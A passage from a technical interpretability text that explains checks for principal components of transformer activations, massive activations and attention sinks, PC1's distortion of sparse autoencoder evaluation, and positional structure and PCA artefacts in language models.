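They offer two explanations for the gaps. The singular vectors came only from training data, so they may miss directions that vary only in new situations. Or the directions may have been present in the training data but varied too little to rank highly, as with the hard feature. Adding unusual text to the sample would help in the first case but might not in the second.

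The experiments used small models and simplified the queries and keys of one attention head at a time, not feed-forward neurons. The results still show that testing a component on more text of the same kind is not enough to predict how the model will behave on other kinds of text.

### Five checks

The first checks below need only recorded activations, and the last changes the model's activations as it runs. A component that fails an early check may not be worth testing further.

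1. Refit on new text, including text of a different kind. The comparison should be between subspaces, not individual axes. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses principal cosines, which are the singular values of V₁ᵀV₂, where the columns of V₁ and V₂ are the components from the two fits. Two identical planes score 1 and 1, and two perpendicular planes score 0 and 0. As a baseline, the researcher should shuffle each neuron's activations in both samples and refit, because neurons with very large variances can produce matching components without any co-activation.

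2. Remove position means. For each position in the passage, average the activations over many passages, subtract that average from every token at that position, and refit. If the component disappears, it described position or something that usually occurs there, such as a title. Running the model on random tokens, as Wang does to estimate positional signals, separates the two explanations, because random text has no titles.

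3. Drop special tokens, such as markers for the start and end of a text, and refit. In a model that reads from left to right, a marker at position 1 has the same activations in every passage, so removing position means already sets it to zero. To tell the two causes apart, the researcher should apply this check to the original activations as well. It also helps to calculate what share of the component's variance comes from its ten most extreme tokens, since ordinary words can have extreme values too.

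4. Compare an untrained model with the same architecture and text. A component that appears in both does not depend on training and probably reflects the architecture or the repetition of common tokens. In the networks that Lampinen and colleagues studied, a linear classifier could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy, so a nameable property is not evidence of learning. The reverse inference is also unsafe. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 holds up to 93 per cent of the residual stream's variance in Pythia-160M and about 5 per cent or less in untrained copies, but training can produce bookkeeping as well as feature groups.

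5. Ablate the component and compare the effect with that of random directions. To remove only a component's variation, replace each activation vector x by x − (vᵀ(x − μ))v, where v is the component and μ the mean. Random directions should match the component in number and, in a second comparison, in the size of the change. In the six-neuron example, removing PC1 changes the activations by an average squared length of 4.1, while removing a random direction changes them by only 1.5.

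The details of an ablation can determine its result. Wang deleted the top two principal components from the middle of GPT-2, including their mean, at every layer. The model's average loss on ordinary text rose by 7.0 nats, compared with 0.1 for random pairs of directions. Quemy kept the mean, changed only the final layer, and found no loss from removing the variation along the top two directions there. The results are compatible, because later layers may depend on a constant value that Wang's deletion removes and Quemy's preserves.

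Wang also measured how well models copy a repeated sequence of random tokens. In GPT-Neo-125M, deleting random pairs of directions reduced this ability by 60 to 98 per cent, so Wang excluded the model from the comparison. Without the random control, almost any pair of directions would have seemed essential to copying.

To count as a feature group, a component must have a specific effect when ablated, as well as a larger one than random directions produce. Ablating a component named "weekdays" should make the model worse at predicting weekdays and leave its other predictions mostly unchanged. A group of neurons also needs a control group of other neurons with similar activation sizes and equally long output vectors, because ablating random directions spreads the change over the whole layer.

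## Massive activations and the first principal component

In the middle layers of many language models, the first principal component (PC1) of the residual stream mainly separates a few tokens with massive activations from the rest. Models need these extreme values to control attention, so deleting PC1 can ruin their predictions. But PC1 gives almost no information about the text's content or about which neurons work together.

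### Rogue dimensions

Work on cosine similarity gave an early sign of the problem. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is a sum over coordinates, Σ uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖), so each coordinate's contribution can be calculated separately. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reports these contributions for four models with 768 coordinates per layer. In layer 11 of XLNet, one of the four, a single coordinate contributed 99.6 per cent of the average similarity between random pairs of tokens.

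Timkey and van Schijndel used the term "rogue dimensions" for coordinates that dominate the similarities between a model's representations. When they removed five of these from the final layer of GPT-2, the recalculated similarities explained only 23 per cent of the variance in the original ones. But when they set coordinates to zero one at a time in the models' last four layers, they found that the rogue dimensions did not dominate the models' predictions.

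Centring the data before PCA removes the large mean of XLNet's most extreme coordinate, which was 180 in the final layer compared with about −0.08 for the others. But rogue dimensions also have unusually high variance, which centring does not change.

### Where massive activations occur

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, looked at individual values instead of whole coordinates. They count a value as massive if its size is above 100 and roughly 1,000 or more times the median in that layer. These are the largest values they found in one layer of three models:

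| Model | Largest | Second | Third | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,015 | 0.3 |

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear in only two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they appear only on the first token, and in Mixtral they appear on the first token and on some common words such as "and" and "of". The first token seems to have massive activations because of its position. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) fed a LLaMA model each token in its vocabulary as the first token of a text, and the great majority produced unusually long vectors.

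Sun and colleagues distinguish massive activations from outlier features, which are coordinates with large values on many tokens. They found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations.

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations emerge abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that they emerge within one layer, and that their direction then remains stable. This stability matters for PCA because vectors that point the same way add their variance to a single component.

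Massive activations usually come from an early feed-forward block. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tested this in Llama 3 8B by removing the first feed-forward block's output at the beginning-of-sequence token only. That token's vector then stayed within twice the length of other tokens' vectors, instead of the usual hundred times or more. Some models, including Pythia 410M, build up the massive activation in several stages, and removing one stage has only a partial effect.

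### How massive activations support attention sinks

An attention head gives every available token a weight, and the weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to fetch from earlier tokens still has to put its weight somewhere. Many heads put it on the first token, whatever that token is, and a token used this way is called an attention sink.

Sun and colleagues traced how massive activations help to create sinks in LLaMA2-7B:

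1. A feed-forward block writes huge values into two coordinates on the first token.
2. The next attention block normalises each token's vector to a standard size. On the first token, little remains except those two coordinates, so the result is almost the same for every text.
3. The head computes a key from this vector and compares it with the queries of later tokens. The first token gets a slightly positive score, while most other tokens get negative ones.
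4. The head converts the scores to weights by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. With invented scores of 1 for the sink and −5 for each of 100 other tokens, the sink gets 80 per cent of the weight.
5. The sink contributes nearly the same vector to every later token, so the head's output is close to a constant.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues add that the sink's contribution is close to zero, so a head can attend to it and have almost no effect. When they prevented the massive activation in Llama 3 8B, the share of heads that used the opening marker as a sink fell from 85–100 per cent to zero.

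Models apparently need some constant of this kind. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 whose attention heads each had an extra learned key and value that did not belong to any token. This model performed as well as the standard version but developed no massive activations. The team did not test this on larger models.

### Why one token in a hundred can dominate the variance

Variance depends on squared distances, so a small number of distant tokens can outweigh all the others. Suppose that ordinary tokens have a total variance of 1 over all coordinates, and that a share p of tokens lies a distance D away in a common direction. The displacement adds a variance of p(1 − p)D² along that direction. If ordinary variation along it is negligible, PC1's share of the total is

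p(1 − p)D² / (1 + p(1 − p)D²)

If 1.3 per cent of tokens deviate by 50 times the ordinary spread, the displacement adds 0.013 × 0.987 × 2,500 = 32.1 times the ordinary variance. PC1 then accounts for 32.1/33.1, or 97 per cent, of the total variance. With a deviation of about 9 times the ordinary spread, it would account for half.

The figure of 1.3 per cent is realistic for short passages. In one sample from Delisle and Tan, 128 passages contained 9,811 GPT-2 tokens, so 1.3 per cent of the tokens were the first in their passage. PC1's share is lower in longer passages, where first tokens are rarer. The table compares Delisle and Tan's measurements in the middle of Pythia-160M with values from the formula, assuming that only first tokens deviate and that D = 50.

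| Tokens per passage | Calculated share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 95% | 88% |
| 512 | 83% | 67% |
| About 2,050 | 55% | 33% |

The trend in Pythia is the same, although the calculation is not meant to fit that model, in which other tokens also have massive activations. Saying that PC1 explains 90 per cent of a layer's variance therefore means little without giving the passage length.

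Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a related result for uncentred data. Let M be the squared length of the massive token's vector, R the total squared length of all the other vectors in the passage, and α the share of R that lies along the massive token's direction. The largest singular value s₁ then satisfies

s₁² ≥ M + αR

The right-hand side is the amount of the passage's activation that lies along the massive token's direction. The direction that captures the most activation must capture at least this much. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, s₁ was almost equal to the length of the first token's vector.

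### PC1's share in different layers

In Delisle and Tan's main experiments, on ten models, PC1 held between 70 per cent (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9 per cent (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance in a middle layer. They also measured every layer of Pythia-160M and of three untrained copies with different random weights:

| Point in the model | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
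| Layer 0 | 9.8% | 4.4–4.6% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layer 4 | 93.3% | 3.8–4.6% |
| Layer 8 | 87.3% | 4.1–4.5% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 4.0–4.5% |
| Layer 11 | 64.0% | 4.1–4.4% |
| After final normalisation | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

The dominant PC1 therefore comes from training, not from the architecture and the text alone. It appears early in training. In two other Pythia models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that massive activations emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000.

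The share falls towards the end of the network because the vectors become more similar in length. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that the first token's vector stops growing or shrinks, while the other tokens' vectors become much longer. The final normalisation then gives all the vectors a similar length.

### Which tokens are responsible

If a few tokens produce PC1, dropping them and refitting should remove it. Delisle and Tan did this on passages of up to 128 tokens:

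| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no opening marker | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no opening marker | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

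In GPT-2, and in Llama with its usual opening marker, the first token accounts for nearly all of the first principal component's dominance. Without that token, no direction explains more than 4 per cent of the variance, so the ordinary tokens in these two models do not show the compression into a few directions that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe in the middle layers.

Pythia and Qwen also have massive activations on later tokens, and very few are needed to give PC1 most of the variance. In the formula above, one token in 200 at 250 times the ordinary spread would give PC1 a share of 99.7 per cent, the same as Qwen's after the exclusion.

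Llama behaves like Pythia if its input lacks the beginning-of-sequence token. PC1 then still explains 91 per cent of the variance after the first position is dropped, so other tokens must also have massive activations. A researcher could get either result from the same model by changing one tokenizer setting.

Gemma's dominant component depends on the opening marker, even though dropping the first position removed little of it. On passages of up to 512 tokens, doing so left Gemma's share unchanged at 70.79 per cent, which suggests that the first position held padding and the marker came later. Dropping tokens by identity or vector length avoids this mistake.

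### Removing PC1 while the model runs

Sun and colleagues tested how much models depend on massive activations by changing only those values. In LLaMA2-7B, setting four of them to zero in the layer where they first appear raised perplexity too high for the computer to represent. Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero had no effect. Replacing the massive values with their averages left perplexity unchanged at 5.47 on one set of texts. The model's performance depends on these values being large, but hardly on their small variations from text to text.

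Delisle and Tan ran a similar test on PC1 in a middle layer. For "deleted", they replaced every token's PC1 score with the overall mean. For "position mean", they replaced it with the mean score for the token's position in the passage. The figures are average losses in nats per token.

| Model | Unchanged | PC1 deleted | Position mean | PC2 deleted | Random direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
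| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.75 | 2.60 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.98 | 4.20 | 4.05 | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.58 | 2.59 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 | 2.98 | 3.01 |

The position means restore GPT-2 and Llama almost completely because the massive activations in these models are on the first token and nearly constant. In Qwen, the position means repair only about two thirds of the damage. This fits the exclusion results, since an average for each position cannot reproduce huge values on tokens whose positions vary.

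The damage also depends on the layer, which may explain why Quemy found none in GPT-2's final layer, where no attention block remains to use a sink. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 direction from the output of a single early feed-forward block, and the loss rose from 2.60 to 10.91. Restoring PC1 in the middle layer lowered the loss only to 10.82, presumably because the layers in between had already been disrupted. In GPT-2, removing PC1 from the output of either of the two blocks that write most strongly along it caused no damage, so not every model depends on a single block.

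### Why a necessary direction need not describe a group

PC1 recurs in new text and has a much larger effect than a random direction, so it passes two of the tests for a feature group. It fails the specificity test, because disabling attention sinks should affect predictions of every kind.

A token's score on the first principal component reflects little besides the length of the token's vector. Delisle and Tan found a correlation above 0.999 between score and length in the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B. The scores predict a token's position only weakly and its frequency hardly at all.

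Delisle and Tan tested this more directly by training simple classifiers on residual-stream vectors to recognise sentiment, news topics and emotions. For Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy was 86.4 per cent with or without PC1. With PC1 alone, it was 38.4 per cent, not far above the roughly 35 per cent expected from guessing. Nearly all the information the classifiers could use was therefore in the other directions, which accounted for 3 per cent of the variance.

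PC1's loadings don't identify a group of neurons either, because they are weights on residual-stream coordinates. To find the neurons that produced the massive values, a researcher would have to trace those values back to the feed-forward block where they first appear.

### Inflated scores and unstable features

A dominant PC1 also distorts the evaluation of other methods. If w is PC1's share of the variance, the unexplained share of the total is

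w × (unexplained share of PC1) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share of the rest)

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. The overall score then understates the error in the remaining directions by a factor of 1/(1 − w). For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Other summaries can have the same problem. A summary of GPT-2 using only PC1 would explain 97 per cent of the total variance but none of the variance outside PC1.

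PC1 also affects which SAE features appear important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no close match in an SAE trained from another random start. Among 50 features chosen at random, 19 to 27 would lack a match.

The instability arises because an SAE can build PC1 in many ways. Let v be PC1 and u any direction at right angles to it. Two features tilted by an angle θ from v in opposite directions are

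d₊ = cos θ v + sin θ u and d₋ = cos θ v − sin θ u

Adding a/(2 cos θ) of each gives exactly av, because the two parts along u cancel. If θ is 80 degrees, removing both features leaves a squared error of a², but removing only one leaves 8.3a², because nothing cancels the remaining feature's part along u. Each feature therefore seems very important on its own. Another training run may use a different u and find different features.

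Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the part of each top feature orthogonal to PC1. In four models, removing that part reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the average damage.

Their standard SAEs limit how many features are active but not how strongly they activate, so tilted features incur no extra penalty. If activation strength were penalised, the penalty for the pair at 80 degrees would be 5.8 times that for a single feature along v. Adding such a penalty in GPT-2 raised the recurrence rate of the top 50 features from 6 to 95 per cent, with almost no change in reconstruction error. The original type of SAE, which includes this penalty, had recurrence rates of at least 95 per cent in all eight models tested.

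### Comparing the remedies

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove PC1 before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the models with unstable top features, this raised the share of top features that recurred from 4–40 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. Excluding from the ranking any features partly aligned with PC1, without changing the SAE, worked about as well.

They also compared this method with three kinds of preprocessing. The table gives the share of variance outside PC1 that each SAE left unexplained, measured on all tokens.

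| Preparation of the activations | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring only | 13.7% | 22.1% | 32.3% | 19.8% |
| PC1 removed, then restored | 13.4% | 21.9% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| Each token centred and scaled to the same length | 13.8% | 22.2% | 47.4% | 19.5% |
| Whitening | 13.4% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
| Very long vectors left out of training | 7,687% | 185% | 25,329% | 2,427% |

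Whitening rescales the principal components to nearly equal variance. In Qwen, it did slightly better than removing PC1, but it gives PC1 less weight and so raised the total error to 2.4 times the standard value.

The results in the last row look very poor because those SAEs had to reconstruct massive activations without having seen any in training. On tokens with ordinary vectors, their error was close to the standard SAE's in three of the four models and higher in Qwen.

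These results do not carry over directly to a summary of co-activation. An SAE that replaces part of a running model must handle every token, whereas a researcher looking for groups can leave some tokens out. For PCA, the options are as follows:

- **Ignoring PC1** requires no new calculation, but PC2 and later components may still reflect the massive tokens if these differ from ordinary tokens in more than one direction.
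- **Filtering by vector length** removes the cause. In layer 7 of Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan left out the 0.8 per cent of tokens with vectors more than 5 times the median length. PC1's share fell from 99.7 to 2.9 per cent, and cut-offs of 10 and 20 gave the same result. In layer 30, a cut-off of 20 removed nothing and left PC1 with 75 per cent, so the cut-off needs checking in every layer.
- **Scaling every token to the same length** limits the influence of massive tokens, but it also discards differences in strength between ordinary tokens.
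- **Standardising every coordinate** is Timkey and van Schijndel's remedy for rogue dimensions. Two coordinates with spikes on the same tokens can then contribute at most 2 to an eigenvalue, out of a total of 4,096 in a model of Llama's width. But the spikes determine the scale of those two coordinates, so their variation on ordinary tokens shrinks to almost nothing.
- **Whitening** is useless before PCA, because a fully whitened dataset has the same variance in every direction and leaves nothing to rank.

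Filtering by length seems the best choice for studying co-activation, because it leaves the relations among ordinary tokens unchanged. Reporting how many tokens the filter removed, and which ones, would let others judge whether it also removed something of interest.

### From the residual stream to neurons

All of these PC1 shares describe the residual stream, and Sun and colleagues also defined massive activations there, not inside the feed-forward block. Neuron activations need not be extreme when the residual stream is, because GPT-2 and Llama normalise each token's vector before it enters the feed-forward block. A vector a thousand times longer than the others therefore enters at about the same size as them. The neurons would still respond unusually to its direction, but probably not 50 times as strongly. If 1.3 per cent of tokens deviated by 3 times the ordinary spread, they would add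 only about 10 per cent of the variance.

The participation ratios that Jha and Reagen measured for feed-forward neurons suggest that PC1 explains a smaller share of the variance. At the four layer widths tabulated earlier, the ratios were 20 to 29, which means that PC1 explains at most 19 to 22 per cent. However, these ratios are for the median layer of small models, so one or two layers could still have a dominant component.

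The most likely exceptions are the early layers that write the massive activations, where a few neurons must be extremely active on the affected tokens or have very large output weights. Delisle and Tan give an example from DINOv2, an image model in which PC1 held 96 per cent of the residual-stream variance across image patches. Using a method by Jiang and colleagues, they moved the activity of 50 neurons from the patches to an added non-image token. PC1's share fell to 4 per cent, or to 76 per cent when they moved the activity of only two neurons.

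Such neurons are active together and serve a common purpose, so a component that captured them would describe a real group, though one that manages attention rather than representing anything in the text. Some of the 105 neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found to respond to the opening marker in GPT2-medium may have a similar role. To measure how much such neurons shape a layer's leading components, a researcher could run PCA on the layer's neurons with and without the tokens that have massive activations in the residual stream.

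## Position in the text

Leaving out the first token removes one effect of position, but a model's activations also change gradually over the rest of a passage. Neurons whose activations drift together covary even if they respond to unrelated features, and a leading component in PCA can reflect that drift.

### A drift shared by six neurons

In the earlier example of six neurons with two causes, each neuron could also receive the same quantity p, which depends only on a token's position. If p rises steadily through every passage, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and is unrelated to the two causes, it raises every entry of the covariance matrix by 1. This adds 6 to the eigenvalue of "all six together" and leaves the other eigenvalues unchanged.

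| | Without drift | With drift |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation within a group | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Correlation between groups | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| PC1 (all six together) | 4.1 of 9 (46%) | 10.1 of 15 (67%) |
| PC2 (one group minus the other) | 2.9 of 9 (32%) | 2.9 of 15 (19%) |

The two groups now look closely related, although neither has changed. Drift can also produce spurious groups. If neurons 1, 2 and 4 rose with position while 3, 5 and 6 fell, PC1 would have an eigenvalue of 6.9 and would give the rising and falling neurons loadings of opposite sign, a split that matches neither cause.

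Subtracting each neuron's average at each position removes p, whatever its shape, and restores the original covariance matrix. But the averages are estimated from a limited number of passages, so the subtraction also removes some ordinary variation, about 10 per cent with ten passages and 0.1 per cent with a thousand.

### Separating position from context

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, extended this subtraction to a split into four parts. For the activation vector of passage c at position t, they write

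h_ct = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_ct

Here μ is the mean over all tokens. The position part, pos_t, is the mean at position t over all passages, minus μ. The context part, ctx_c, is the mean over passage c, also minus μ, and the remainder is whatever is left. An invented example with one neuron, two passages and two positions shows the arithmetic:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
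| Passage A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Passage B | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Mean | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |

The activation of 9 is the sum of the mean (4.5), the position effect (1.5), the context effect (2.5) and a remainder (0.5). The total squared deviation from the mean is 35, of which position accounts for 9, context for 25 and the remainder for 1.

These figures add up because the passages are equally long. For the same reason, the covariance matrix C of many neurons is the sum of a position matrix C_pos, a context matrix and a remainder matrix. The share of any component v's variance that comes from position is therefore vᵀC_pos v / vᵀCv. In the six-neuron example, this share is 6/10.1, or 59 per cent, for PC1 and zero for PC2.

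Song and Zhong applied the method to the layer outputs of several language models, using 6,400 passages. These are their averages over layers for web text:

| Model | Dimensions of the position part | Relative size | Overlap with the context part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The position part can be described in about a dozen dimensions or fewer in all four models, although each vector has hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Its relative size is its largest singular value divided by that of all the centred activations. Squaring this ratio to compare variances shows that the strongest positional direction has roughly 70 per cent as much variance as PC1 in GPT-2, but only 2 per cent as much in Llama 2.

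Massive activations make the relative sizes hard to compare. A huge value that recurs on the first token of every passage belongs to the position part and can inflate the ratio, while one on a full stop whose position varies mostly enlarges the denominator. The ratio also depends on the text. Llama 2's was 0.07 on Wikipedia articles and 0.21 on computer code.

The last column gives the average cosine similarity between position vectors and context vectors. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768 coordinates would average about 0.03 in absolute value, so position and context are nearly at right angles in GPT-2 and BERT. They overlap more in Llama 2, where the average reached 0.32 on Wikipedia articles and varied a lot between layers. In such a model, projecting out the positional directions would also remove some information about context. Subtracting the mean vector at each position avoids this.

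The context part also produces covariance between neurons. In GPT-2, context vectors from the same cluster of documents had an average similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for vectors from different clusters. Subtracting the mean at each position preserves these differences between documents, as it should when searching for feature groups.

### The shape of the position part

When Song and Zhong plotted the position vectors on their top two principal components, neighbouring positions lay close together and the sequence formed a smooth curve, often a spiral. They measured smoothness by expressing the similarities between position vectors as a sum of cosine waves. In GPT-2, the ten lowest frequencies accounted for 99.7 per cent of the pattern of similarities.

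The curve persisted when the text changed, which suggests that it does not come from the way texts usually begin, with titles and introductions. The ten lowest frequencies still accounted for 99.5 per cent in GPT-2 on computer code and 95.6 per cent in BLOOM on random tokens. BERT's curve was less smooth, at 70 per cent on code. In the last few layers of the models, the position part sometimes collapsed into fewer dimensions. Song and Zhong also found that smoothness depends on the training data, and a transformer trained on something other than language, such as addition problems, may lack it.

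GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of 1,024 positions and adds the matching one to each token's vector before the first layer. Ning and colleagues describe these positional embeddings as a helix in many dimensions. A simple helix circles in two dimensions while moving forward in a third.

Representing positions as points on a circle would suit attention well. If position t lies at (cos ωt, sin ωt), the dot product of positions t and s is cos(ω(t − s)), which depends only on the distance between them. An attention head could therefore favour tokens a fixed number of places back by rotating one of the two vectors through a fixed angle.

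Song and Zhong report that GPT-2's position vectors grow more than a hundredfold in length across the layers, and that the vectors before and after the first layer are nearly at right angles. The curves in later layers are therefore not simply the initial vectors carried forward in the residual stream.

### Models with rotary position encoding

Llama, Qwen and Gemma use rotary position encoding, in which each attention head rotates its queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the distance between their tokens. These models add no position vector to the residual stream.

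The residual stream nevertheless acquires one. In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) continued training several versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, including one that kept rotary encoding and one with no position encoding. They then averaged the activations at each position over 32,000 samples.

After the first layer, only about the first four positions had distinct averages. By layer 7, all positions had distinct averages, spread evenly along a curve, even without position encoding. This is possible because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output differs from the rest, and later layers pass the difference on.

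Dong and colleagues observed this spread in a version without position encoding whose attention reached back only 512 tokens. The number of distinct positions grew by 512 with each layer. A rotary model therefore has no counterpart at its input to the helix in GPT-2's embeddings, but a positional curve still develops in its later layers.

### Waves that come from PCA

A curve in a plot of principal components is weak evidence that a model represents position with waves, because PCA produces waves from almost any data that change smoothly, even if nothing in the data oscillates.

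Suppose that each neuron's average activation follows a random walk through the passage, so each value is the previous one plus a random step. With many neurons and T positions, the scores on component k at position t are close to a multiple of cos(πkt/T), and the component explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61 per cent for PC1, 15 per cent for PC2 and 7 per cent for PC3. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derived this result in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018), a study of the path that a network's parameters take during training.

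The waves arise because distant positions differ most, so PC1 contrasts the beginning of the passage with the end. PC2 scores must be uncorrelated with PC1 scores, so PC2 contrasts the middle with the two ends, which is the largest remaining difference. Each later component adds another bend. Plotting PC1 against PC2 gives an arch, and adding PC3 gives a twisting curve that is easy to mistake for part of a helix.

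Geneticists met the problem earlier, in maps of principal components of human genetic variation. The maps showed broad waves across continents, which some researchers interpreted as traces of ancient migrations. *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) showed that similar waves appear whenever genetic similarity simply declines with distance.

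A theorem by Song and Zhong makes the same point about position vectors. Let G be the table of cosine similarities between them, and let Ĝ be an approximation to G built from the k lowest-frequency cosine waves. Then some Ĝ satisfies

(1/T)‖G − Ĝ‖ ≤ 6D/(8k)ᵐ

where ‖ ‖ is the largest singular value and D measures how abruptly the similarities change, using differences of order m. If D is moderate, a few waves are enough. The proof uses nothing about transformers, so the low rank and low frequencies follow from smoothness and are not separate evidence of a wave-like code.

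Shinn (2023), in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, identifies a second cause, which is the same pattern occurring at shifted times or places. Neurons that each respond to a different range of positions fit this description. Suppose that a passage has seven equal segments and that each of six neurons has an activation of 1 in two neighbouring segments and 0 elsewhere. Neuron 1 is active in segments 1 and 2, neuron 2 in segments 2 and 3, and so on. The scores on PC1 are then:

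| Segment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 score | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.94 | −0.42 |

The scores trace one full wave, although no neuron is active more than once. The component accounts for 38 per cent of the variance and gives all six neurons nonzero loadings, so it doesn't isolate the neurons for any one range.

Shinn also found that ordinary cross-validation fails to detect these phantom oscillations, because new smooth data produce the same waves. To test for an effect of position in a language model, it helps to compare the loadings, rather than the curves, from two separate sets of passages. Averages over a few passages still contain some of the passages' content, which changes smoothly because neighbouring tokens share a topic. This content produces similar curves in both sets but unrelated loadings. If the loadings match, the neurons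 depend on position.

Even then, the oscillation may come from PCA. Repeating the analysis on the first half of each passage is one way to check. In the random-walk case, PC2 completes one cycle whether the data cover 1,024 positions or only the first 512, whereas a real oscillation keeps the same wavelength in tokens. This check is easy to run on GPT-2's positional embeddings, which are a fixed table of numbers. Plotting single neurons or coordinates against position also helps, because a real wave should be visible in at least some of them.

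None of these comparisons shows that the model uses its positional directions. That takes an intervention.

### Neurons and SAE features that follow position

The most direct evidence about neurons comes from *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023), a study of Meta's OPT models, which have ReLU neurons and learned positional embeddings. Voita and colleagues recorded only whether each neuron was active and looked for neurons whose activity depended mainly on position. In the smaller models, they found sets of neurons that indicate ranges of positions, much like the six in the example above. Larger models encoded position less explicitly.

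Such neurons form a real group, although sorting neurons by when they fire does not show whether they affect the output.

SAEs also learn features that follow position. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, examined public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which uses rotary encoding. They call a feature dense if it is active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. SAEs are supposed to learn rarely active features, so dense ones might be artefacts of training.

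To test this, they removed the subspace spanned by the dense features of a layer 25 SAE from the activations and trained a new SAE on the result. It learned almost no dense features. When they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE still learned many dense ones. The result was the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense features.

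This is good evidence that dense features reflect something in the activations. It does not show that the language model uses them, since an SAE would need dense features to reconstruct any direction that varies on most tokens. Moreover, the test covered the last layer, whereas many of the positional features are in the first ten layers.

Dense features tend to come in pairs with opposite directions. An SAE's feature activations cannot be negative, so it takes two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions around its average. A count of dense features therefore overstates the number of separate signals.

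To find positional features, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues projected the activations from 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens onto each dense feature's direction. They computed the rank correlation of these projections with three distances: from the start of the passage, from the last line break and from the last full stop. They counted a feature as positional if any of these correlations exceeded 0.4 in absolute value. Features that track the start of the passage occur throughout the model, while those that track sentences and paragraphs are common only before layer 10. Adding artificial line breaks did not affect the paragraph features, so these features appear to track real paragraph breaks.

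Subtracting the mean activation at each position in the passage cannot remove the effect of position within a sentence or paragraph, because sentences begin at different places in different passages. A researcher who suspects that a component tracks position within the sentence should also average activations over tokens at the same distance from the last full stop.

### What happens when position is removed

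Sun, Stolfo and colleagues identified the positional features by correlation and did not test how removing them affects predictions. Song and Zhong offer indirect evidence from GPT-2's attention weights that the model uses positional features. They calculated the part of each head's attention scores that comes from position vectors alone. In more than 43 per cent of heads, this part was highest at the token's own position for over 80 per cent of positions. Because the position vectors change smoothly, nearby tokens also get high scores, which could explain why many heads attend mostly to recent tokens.

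Dong and colleagues intervened directly. They removed either the position part or the content (everything that is not an average over samples) from early tokens inside the attention blocks and measured perplexity:

| Removed | No position encoding | Rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.56 | 6.06 |
| Position part of the first four tokens | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
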